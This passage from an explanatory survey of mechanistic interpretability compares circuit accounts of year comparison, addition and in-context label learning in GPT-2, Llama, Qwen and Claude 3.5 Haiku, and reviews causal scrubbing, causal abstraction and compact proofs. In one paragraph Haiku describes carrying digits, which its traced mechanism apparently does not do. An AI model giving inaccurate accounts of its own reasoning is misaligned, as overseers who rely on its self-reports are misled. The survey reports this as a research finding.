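| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | higher numbers | recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP layer and two more heads |
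| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | later years, which is wrong | same circuit |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY itself, which is wrong | other heads and MLP layers |

On the fourth prompt, the model makes the mistake we would expect if a mechanism for finding later years had become active in the wrong context. The last prompt shows that the model does not always use the circuit when it would help. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The MLP layers could still be looking up a memorised list of later years for each start year.

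### The same task through a transcoder

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used this circuit to test cross-layer transcoders, the tool behind the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. They made a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely answers. They then measured what these features did for about 100 different start years.

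The result broadly agreed with the earlier study. Information flowed from the start year to the last position, and the most influential features, often in late layers, promoted large numbers. One feature also responded to prices and percentages, which fits the earlier finding that the circuit works on prices.

But the features depended on the start year in unexpected ways. One of the most influential features promoted end years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would support 62 even after a start year of 90. Another affected the answer only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. One feature promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

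Some features had no clear counterpart in the original study. After an odd start year, one feature promoted even end years and suppressed odd ones. In ordinary text, it fired before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interpret it as a general feature for opposites. Another feature promoted multiples of five. These patterns don't help the model predict a later year, but they may help explain which later years it gives higher probability.

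Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt with the start year 1711, so it is unsurprising that some of them work only near 11. These narrow features could still mean that GPT-2 small relies on many special cases. Goodfire acknowledge that combining results over several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. They also looked only at features at the last position, so they did not reconstruct the part of the circuit in which heads carry the start year to that position.

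The comparison also relied on calculating each feature's contribution to the logits separately. For several features, this calculation did not match the texts that activated them most. Goodfire could not explain the mismatch but suggested that it might come from interactions between features, or from applying a method designed for transformers to a transcoder. Ablating the features in GPT-2 small itself, for all start years, would show which of them the model needs.

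### Addition by many narrow rules

Researchers have proposed more competing explanations for addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, another open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 - 68 =", covering the four basic operations on numbers up to 300.

In Llama3-8B, a circuit of six attention heads and all the MLP layers was enough for addition, with a faithfulness of 97 per cent. Separate heads copied the first number, the second number and the operator to the last position. A linear probe could read the answer there reliably only from layer 16 on, so the researchers looked for the calculation in the later MLP layers.

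About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get most answers right. When the team plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, many showed simple patterns. Some responded to a range of numbers, others to a remainder or to particular digits. These are four of the neurons for addition:

| Layer and neuron | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 16, 10226 | first number up to 50, second up to 100 |
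| 17, 1463 | either number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 31, 2919 | sum has 6 as its tens digit |
| 31, 9208 | sum is in the 250s or close to them |

Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics, and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Neurons that respond to the sum tend to promote matching answers directly. For example, neuron 9208 most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259. Neurons that respond to only one of the numbers being added often pass information to later layers.

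For 36 + 59, neuron 10226 should be active, because both numbers are in its range, and the other three should not. As an invented example, one neuron in a later layer might add 1 to the logits of all numbers from 90 to 99, and another might add 1 to the logits of all numbers ending in 5. The logits of 92 and 85 would then each rise by 1, but the logit of 95 would rise by 2. With enough overlapping rules, the right answer can get the highest logit even though no single neuron identifies it.

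A program assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. It matched a neuron to a heuristic if the heuristic predicted at least 60 per cent of the prompts that activated the neuron most. The team had defined the types by looking at neurons, so the high percentage partly reflects how well they chose their categories. The ablations are more convincing. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and usually did less harm to other prompts. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt did much more damage than removing the same number from heuristics that did not apply.

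The account predicts errors less well. Slightly more neurons applied to prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, whereas fewer should apply if the model fails because it lacks suitable rules. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They argue that these models represent a number as a point on several circles and a line, a shape they call a generalised helix:

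helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix that the researchers fitted to the model's activations, and T is the number of steps in one full turn. The models then add numbers by combining their angles, much as small networks trained on modular addition do with the clock algorithm. But here the periods suit decimal numbers, and the line helps distinguish 95 from 195, which are at the same point on all four circles.

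For 36 + 59, the positions as fractions of a turn are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the position indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | at or near 95 |

The circles complement one another, as in the modular-addition networks. The numbers 94 and 96 are very close to 95 on the circle with period 100, but the circles with shorter periods separate them clearly.

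To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a prompt with a different first number and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21 on average at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's actual activation. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

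Unlike the usual logit difference, this measure leaves out the logits of wrong answers, so a patch that also raised the logits of 85 or 195 would get the same score. The helix worked less well for some other tasks. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, for example, the helix recovered 5.16 of a possible 7.86, less than a general-purpose summary of the activations with no assumed shape. Models may therefore represent other properties of numbers that matter more for tasks other than addition.

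In GPT-J, the researchers traced the calculation through the layers:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to produce the helix for the sum.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

They also fitted cosine formulas to the inputs of 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent of the model's total. Replacing these inputs with the formulas' predictions preserved roughly 75 per cent of the performance that the real inputs gave.

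The crucial second step remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this calculation. They also say the clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, even though that model was the most accurate at addition.

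### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues first traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Lindsey and colleagues extended the analysis. The attribution graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, as features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, as features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate what the team call a lookup-table feature, which in turn activates features for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model does not have to carry a 1, because the rough estimate rules out 85.

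When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The graph for this longer prompt contained the same kinds of features as before. It includes steps that Haiku's explanation leaves out, but it is incomplete, so it cannot rule out a carrying step elsewhere in the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition through a separate process.

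The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9 = 18. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature for addition beyond simple arithmetic prompts.

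The model can also use such a result as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also contribute to 27 when other features indicate that a multiplication follows.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The three studies differ in what they measured:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Llama3.1-8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
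| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 | 0 to 99 |
| Main unit | neuron | direction in the residual stream | transcoder feature |
| Proposed method | many independent rules | adding angles | rough size plus last digit |

Haiku may add differently from the open models, but a difference between models can't fully explain why the first two studies disagree, because both tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The prompts may matter more. GPT-J got 23 per cent of additions right in the first study and 80.5 per cent in the second, which used smaller numbers and added instructions to the prompt. Both teams ran their patching experiments only on problems the model got right, but the two sets of problems were different.

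The accounts also describe different levels, and at least some of the rules could be a consequence of the helix. Suppose a neuron's input is

cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10)

and the neuron fires only when this exceeds 0.9. The value is 1 for sums ending in 5 and at most 0.81 for all others, so the neuron follows the rule "the sum ends in 5". With a period of 100, a peak at 95 and a threshold of 0.95, it fires for sums from 90 to 100 and again from 190. That looks like a range heuristic. Haiku's features for the last digit and the approximate size would fit the same description.

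Both studies of GPT-J also found the answer in similar layers. Nikankin and colleagues could read it with a probe from layer 17 on, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum forms in layers 14 to 18. Nikankin and colleagues accept the earlier finding that models use wave-like number features, but regard these features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

Researchers still disagree about what the later neurons take as input. In the helix account, earlier layers compute the sum and later layers convert it into an answer. If the heuristics are independent, many neurons could respond directly to the two original numbers, with no shared representation of the sum. Both accounts may be partly right, since the cosine formulas leave about a quarter of the neurons' performance unexplained.

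To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could replace the helix for 95 with the helix for 96 after layer 18 as GPT-J processes 36 + 59, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If later layers rely on the helix, the model should answer 96, and neurons for sums ending in 6 should become active. If they rely on the original numbers, the answer should stay at 95. An intermediate result would provide an estimate of how much each source contributes. Repeating the experiment on the prompts from both studies would also show whether the mechanism changes for larger numbers.

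*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B uses base-10 addition even for months, weekdays and 24-hour times. As *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the finding, the same compact circuit handles ordinary sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14, which corresponds to February. A model that represented the 12 months on a separate circle would not need to compute 14.

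This is evidence against a separate set of rules for each kind of question, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the helix or the heuristics. A model could reuse a whole set of heuristic neurons, just as Haiku reuses its lookup-table feature in citations. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* calls the circuit a truly general and reliable algorithm, but its use on many kinds of question doesn't show that it is reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that Llama3.1-8B, like the other two models, made more mistakes as the numbers grew, even below 100.

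## Learning labels from examples in three open models

The studies of addition are hard to compare, partly because the teams used different prompts and methods. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how a model learns made-up labels from a handful of examples. They ran many of the same experiments on three open models from different developers: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They posted the preprint on 4 November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to respond to it or rerun the released code.

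One of their prompts contains these sentences:

| Sentence | Class | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The omelet was folded over melted cheese | food | foo |
| a wonderful, heartfelt film | praise | bar |
| an absolute joy to read | praise | bar |
| The pancakes were stacked with syrup | food | foo |
| The steak rested before it was sliced | food | ? |

The prompt has an arrow between each sentence and its label, but it does not include the classes. The right answer is "foo", which the model can't have learned in training because the labels are arbitrary. An ordinary induction head couldn't determine the answer either, because it would match the arrow to earlier arrows, two of which are followed by "foo" and two by "bar".

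### From the examples to the answer

Gao and Gao propose that the model stores each label together with the class of the sentence before it, then looks up the class of the last sentence. In Qwen3-4B, the steps are:

1. Heads in the middle layers add the class of each sentence to the residual stream at its label. The first "foo" then carries the information that it followed a sentence about food.
2. At the last arrow, other heads write the class of the final sentence, which is also food. Two of them, 22.10 and 23.26, carry 40 per cent of the effect of changing that class.
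3. About ninety reader heads attend from the last arrow to labels with a matching class and copy them. Here they attend to both "foo" tokens.
4. Heads and MLP layers near the output turn what the readers copied into a higher logit for "foo".

Two other mechanisms affect the third step. The readers attend to the labels mainly when a signal at the last arrow indicates that some label has occurred more than once. Another 24 heads, which the researchers call brakes, lower the logit of the most recent label, much as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small lowers the logits of repeated words. In this prompt the most recent label is "foo", so the brakes lower the logit of the right answer.

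Removing many heads might damage a model regardless of what those heads do, so Gao and Gao compared each group with the same number of random heads from the same layers. They also chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, to avoid picking heads that had mattered only by chance. Removing twenty readers lowered the logit difference between the two labels by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. Removing the brakes raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Without the brakes, the model favoured whichever label came last, because the readers attend more to recent labels.

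### Separating the key from the value

If the account is right, the label tokens' keys should carry the class, since keys determine where a reader attends, and their values should carry the label, since values determine what the reader copies.

The researchers tested this with paired prompts. In one pair, they exchanged the two labels throughout. In the other, they exchanged the sentences of the two classes and left the labels in place. They then ran the original prompt and patched in only the values, or only the keys, that eight readers would have used on the changed prompt. The table gives the changes in logit difference:

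| What they exchanged | Whole prompt changed | Values patched | Keys patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Sentences | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

The second row is more informative because the label tokens are identical in both prompts, so their keys can differ only if the model has added information about the sentences. As a control, the researchers replaced sentences with others of the same class, and the logit difference hardly changed.

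The separation is imperfect because patching the keys also had some effect when the labels changed. The eight readers accounted for only about a fifth of the effect of exchanging the sentences. Patching keys and values together for every head in layers 21 to 29 reproduced about four fifths of it, but that experiment can't separate the effect of the keys from that of the values.

Gao and Gao had also patched the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer and recovered the full effect of swapping the labels. A reviewer pointed out that this has to happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ nowhere else. Gao and Gao now treat the result only as a check on their code.

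Some classes never became usable keys, however many examples the prompt contained. These included classes defined by digits or by the third letter of a word, which the model did not represent in a form a linear probe could read. When the researchers wrote a class signal into the labels and the last arrow by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50 to 71 per cent, so the later steps can work when the first one fails, though far from perfectly.

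### The repeat signal

Qwen3-4B gives the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. It can still retrieve a label that occurs only once if the other labels repeat. This suggests that the model responds to repetition anywhere in the prompt.

To find the signal, Gao and Gao paired prompts like the one above with copies in which the last two labels were new, so no label repeated. A single direction in the residual stream at the last arrow separated the two kinds of prompt. The average value along it was about 18 with repeats and −21 without. Sixteen duplicate-token heads in early layers supply part of the signal. Ablating them lowered it from 18 to about zero, roughly halfway to −21, while ablating random heads changed it by less than 1. They do not know where the other half comes from. In a later experiment, ablating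 the same sixteen heads lowered the signal only from 18 to 13.

The repeat signal changes where the readers attend. Attention weights add up to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. These heads attend to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Without repeated labels, reader 29.11 gave the first token 91 per cent of its attention. In three readers, adding the repeat signal lowered the first token's attention score by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching labels. Because the softmax is exponential, this increases attention to the matching labels, relative to the first token, by a factor of 6 to 38.

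However, the readers account for only part of the signal's influence. When the researchers removed the signal from the readers' queries and left it in place everywhere else, its effect on the answer shrank by a quarter to a third. The rest of the effect reaches the answer through components the researchers have not identified.

They also trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task to test why a model would develop such a signal. When copying the matching label was always right, no repeat signal formed. When they made the answer unpredictable on prompts without repeats, the signal formed in all four networks that learned the task. This supports the idea that the signal prevents useless copying, although adding or removing it by hand had only part of the expected effect, and the results varied between networks.

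### An equation for attention

Gao and Gao describe each reader's attention to the matching labels with a formula that follows from the softmax:

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

Here m is the share of the head's attention that goes to matching labels, N is the number of labels in the prompt, and n is the number that match. L is how much higher the head scores a matching label than a non-matching one. The constant c covers the rest of the prompt, including the first token. The formula is only arithmetic, so the empirical claim is that L and c stay the same for a given head when the prompt changes.

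Take an invented head with L = 3 and c = 40, so that e^L is about 20.1. In a prompt with twelve examples and two classes, six labels match:

m = 120.5 / (120.5 + 6 + 40) = 0.72

With six classes, only two labels match:

m = 40.2 / (40.2 + 10 + 40) = 0.45

The sharpest readers in Qwen3-4B behaved much like this. The researchers fitted the constants on prompts with twelve examples and two, three, four or six classes. The formula then matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. A tolerance of 0.1 is loose for heads that give the matching labels only a few hundredths of their attention.

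A better test is whether the same constants predict attention on other prompts. They did so fairly well for prompts with one label per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama-3.2-3B. They failed for prompts with eighteen examples, where the median error was 0.15 in Qwen3-4B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B, above the limit of 0.07 the researchers had set. The formula predicted too much attention for more than 90 per cent of heads.

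The invented head should give 0.79 of its attention to nine matching labels out of eighteen. In the real models, extra matching labels mostly split a fixed amount of attention. Reader 29.11 gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine. Gao and Gao could describe this limit but not explain it, so the formula holds only for prompts of about the length used to fit it.

### Keeping only the named heads

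To test the whole circuit, the researchers kept 67 heads and the late MLP layers in Qwen3-4B and replaced the outputs of all the remaining heads, but only at the last arrow. The model processed the rest of the prompt normally, including the label tokens where it stores the classes, so the test covers the lookup but not the storage.

The result depended on the choice of replacement. With averages over ordinary text, the 67 heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. Gao and Gao think these averages were so unlike the heads' normal outputs that the later layers could not work properly. They therefore switched to outputs from similar prompts with the same two labels, either averaged or taken from one other prompt.

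They also removed the unnamed heads one group of layers at a time and found that the 67 heads missed something in layers 20 to 27. Testing heads individually led them to add eight heads from those layers and four from earlier ones, for a total of 79. They later found another 110 by using real words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, which brought the total to 189 of the model's 1,152 heads. As shares of the full model's logit difference, the results were:

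| Heads kept | Replacement | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Rare words as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | one other prompt | 49% | 59% |
| 79 | average | 60% | 77% |
| Similar number of random heads | one other prompt | −18% | 14% |
| 189 | one other prompt | 262% | 211% |
| 189 | average | 269% | 242% |

Gao and Gao summarise the results for 79 heads as about 60 per cent. This is a fair middle value, but it is too high for "foo" and "bar" under the stricter replacement. The named heads clearly do much better than random ones.

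They describe the 189-head circuit as complete within the layers where the lookup happens. But its scores are far above 100 per cent, as some were for the GPT-2 name circuit, because many of the heads it leaves out suppress the behaviour.

The researchers also found a mistake in their first version of the test. Their data listed each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and they had used the next prompt in the list as the replacement. For "foo" and "bar", the next prompt had the same sentences with another pair of made-up labels, so the replaced heads could still carry information about the right answer. With 79 heads, the logit difference had appeared to be 0.49 above the full model's, but after the correction it was 0.28 below. For prompts with real words, the next prompt had the labels swapped, so the same mistake had lowered those results. Correcting it reversed one conclusion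 about SmolLM3-3B.

### Why about ninety readers share the work

Removing any single reader from Qwen3-4B lowers the logit difference by at most 0.09. Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many heads because no single head can change the logits enough. They calculated an upper limit on how much a head can add directly to the logit difference, based on its attention to the labels and the size of what it writes. No head added more than 0.2, so a logit difference of 1.3 requires at least seven heads (1.3 ÷ 0.2 = 6.5). When they swapped the classes, 14 heads produced half the direct change in the answer and 46 produced 80 per cent.

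This explains why one head is not enough, but not why there are ninety rather than seven. The limit also applies only to what a head writes directly to the logits. About a third of the readers' effect is direct, and the rest passes through later heads and MLP layers, which could in principle amplify a weak signal.

Other experiments suggest that the readers do not all carry the same information. If the model needed many readers only for strength, a few stronger ones could replace the rest. With rare words as labels, removing 17 of the 20 main readers lowered the logit difference by 0.89. Quadrupling the strength of the remaining three reduced the loss only to 0.46, and increasing it eightfold made things worse. In another test, the researchers expected that removing the seven heads that wrote most to the answer would lower a logit difference of 0.68 by 0.3 to 0.5. It fell by 0.16, with a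 margin of error that included zero.

The idea of a minimal circuit doesn't suit such a large group. Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test. Many of the reader heads might pass it, but the list would still depend on the labels in the prompt and on a cut-off for very small effects. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", many of the 110 heads added later attend to the same places but barely affect the answer. Gao and Gao therefore describe the readers as a population, defined by the information they read and write. This is a reasonable description of the model, but harder to refute than a claim about particular heads.

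### What repeated in the three models

The researchers counted a link as repeated if the same experiment changed the answer in the same direction, the margin of error excluded zero, and the control had no similar effect. They did not require the effects to be the same size.

| Finding | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys carry the class and values the label | yes | yes | yes |
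| Heads that fit the formula at twelve examples | 127 of 140 | 7 of 8 | 124 of 125 |
| Share of the effect of exchanging classes that twenty readers carry | 57–60% | all | 45–54% |
| Readers act partly through later layers | yes | yes | no |
| Heads that identify the last sentence's class | two main heads | many | many |
| Change in logit difference when researchers add the repeat signal | +0.58 | +0.69 | +0.92 |
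| Removing duplicate-token heads changes the answer as predicted | yes | no | no |

The basic lookup therefore appears in all three models, although the heads and layers differ. Gao and Gao point out that the architecture forces some of this agreement. For example, a transformer can find a label by its class only through that label's key, so any model that uses this kind of lookup must have that part. The readers and the repeat signal are better evidence that training led the models to similar solutions.

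Llama-3.2-3B differs most from the other two models. It still gave a label on 67 per cent of prompts without repeats, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Its heads with the highest induction scores kept some readers attending to the first token, and removing those heads raised the logit difference by about 1. Its brakes were hard to identify individually because no single head changed the logit difference by more than 0.12. Removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

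The link from the duplicate-token heads to the answer is the one that did not replicate in behaviour. Removing these heads changed the repeat signal in the expected direction in all three models. But the logit difference rose by 0.90 in SmolLM3-3B and fell by 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B, and Gao and Gao count neither result as a replication of their finding in Qwen3-4B. They suggest that the ablation also removes other information the heads carry.

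The same kinds of parts appeared in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which the researchers used to study labels that contradict their meaning, such as "animal" for sentences about food. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the logit difference was 5.40 with sensible labels and 0.35 with swapped ones. Half the sum, 2.87, measures the influence of the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, measures that of the words' meanings. As the models grew, the influence of the examples increased faster than that of the meanings, so the largest model followed swapped labels best.

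Other studies support parts of this account. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) had already described how a model finds stored representations similar to the query and copies them, and it found other mechanisms that solve the task in parallel. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced three stages, which she calls abstraction, induction and retrieval, in three model families, but for abstract rules rather than sentence labels. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that the importance of one step in Gemma-2 2B differed between tasks and might increase when the examples were ambiguous. Gao and Gao mostly tested two classes and short sentences, with at most twelve examples except in the failed prediction at eighteen. Their circuit may therefore be only one of several ways these models learn from a prompt.

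## What a complete explanation has to show

The 79 heads that Gao and Gao kept in Qwen3-4B preserved about 60 per cent of the logit difference. Whether this explains how the model learns labels depends on what an explanation has to do. Researchers have held their explanations to six standards, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The analyst has located the right components, so ablating or patching them changes the answer.
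2. The circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.
3. The analyst has described what each component does and tested each description.
4. The explanation predicts what the model does on new kinds of input, including its mistakes.
5. A mechanism that someone builds by hand from the explanation works.
6. The explanation leads to a proof that the model's accuracy is above some minimum.

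The order is approximate, since an explanation can meet a later standard without meeting an earlier one. For instance, Olah's handwritten curve detectors worked, but his team did not report how InceptionV1's own curve circuit behaves when the rest of the network is ablated.

### Why a faithful circuit can remain unexplained

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit contains enough of the network to produce the behaviour, but not how it does so. The full network is perfectly faithful to itself, yet that does not explain the behaviour. Finding a smaller circuit leaves researchers with less to interpret, but they still have to work out how it produces the behaviour.

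Giving a complete explanation is difficult even for tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that each computed XOR correctly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

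One reason is that the analyst has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.5 and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5.

Whole algorithms can be ambiguous too. A network could compute XOR in either of these ways:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

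The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they take different steps to reach it. When a and b are both 1, one algorithm computes "a OR b" and "a AND b", which are both 1, while the other computes "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a", which are both 0. A faithfulness score can't distinguish the algorithms because it measures only the final answer. Researchers have therefore developed tests that also depend on the intermediate steps.

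### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes testing an explanation by swapping a component's output between inputs that differ only in ways the explanation treats as irrelevant to that component. If the explanation is correct, the swap should not affect the model's performance.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to output whether either of the first two is greater than 3. An analyst hypothesizes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results, while component C and the third number play no part.

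On the input (5, 6, 7), the analyst can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B's replacement has to come from a different input, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's can come from any input. A program makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, working back from the output, and measures how much the network's performance changes. The stricter test of the GPT-2 name circuit, which preserved half of the logit difference, used this method.

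Because the replacements come from real inputs, they test whether a component carries relevant information about this input, not whether the model could work without that component.

A wrong hypothesis can still pass, because the test checks only whether the analyst has grouped the inputs correctly, not whether the description of each group is right. If A is described as checking that the first number is 3 or less, the groups are the same and so is the score. A vague hypothesis can pass too. If the analyst treats the whole network as one component that gives the right answer, the test has little to replace, so little can go wrong. Redwood Research suggest starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching the score.

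### Causal abstraction

The replacements in causal scrubbing should leave the model's performance unchanged. In causal abstraction, researchers instead make changes that should alter the model's answer in a way they can predict. They aim to show that a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of what the model does. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

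A standard example is a network that receives four items and computes

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. One candidate algorithm records whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the results.

When both pairs in an input match, the answer is true. The researchers run the network on a second input, where the left pair doesn't match, and copy the activations that are supposed to record the left result into the run on the first input. In the algorithm, the same swap makes the left result false and leaves the right one true, so the answer becomes false. The test succeeds if the network's answer also becomes false. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

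The left result may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually train a map, typically a linear one, to find it. The map rotates the activations so that the result lines up with a few coordinates. Researchers can then swap those coordinates.

Researchers also have to choose in advance which algorithm to test for. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that they may miss the actual structure if they test the wrong hypotheses.

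### Compact proofs

Both methods test only a sample of cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

In these networks, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. If a number is larger by 1, its attention score is higher by about 1.24, so it gets about 3.4 times as much attention. For the sequence 12, 7, 50, 48, a typical head gives 50 about 12 times as much attention as 48. Since 12 and 7 get almost none, 50 gets about 92 per cent of the total.

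The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. Shorter proofs use facts about the network to check fewer cases. For example, a network of this design must be right on 12, 7, 50, 48 if it is right on all the simpler sequences made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 12, 12, 50, 48 and 7, 7, 50, 48.

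Proofs can be shorter still if they use the explanation of the attention head. Since small numbers get little attention, a proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst case for that group. The average results were:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
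| Also use the explanation of the head | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Some short proofs replaced the head's table of attention scores with a simple pattern based on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted this pattern better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method therefore rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

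As with the group-multiplication networks, a low guarantee may reflect a pessimistic proof rather than a bad explanation. For example, the last two proofs in the table use the same explanation, but one estimates the worst case more carefully. Small errors also add up quickly in a proof. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, they had to allow for a combined error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. This problem is likely to be worse in large models, where errors can build up over many layers.

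### Several explanations can pass the same test

Looking at intermediate steps does not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues also applied causal abstraction to their XOR network. They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

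Large models may be less ambiguous, because training requires them to do many things at once. Networks that learned up to four logic functions had fewer explanations than networks that learned one. But size alone did not remove the ambiguity. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for steering a model on familiar prompts, but less reassuring for predicting how it will behave in new situations, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on others.

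Stricter tests can also rule out some of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues accepted any circuit that worked on its own, without checking whether the rest of the network could also do the task. That check, a completeness test, might have excluded many of the 85 circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In the dispute over group multiplication, interventions could not distinguish between the competing explanations, but compact proofs provided evidence for one of them.

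### When the map does the work

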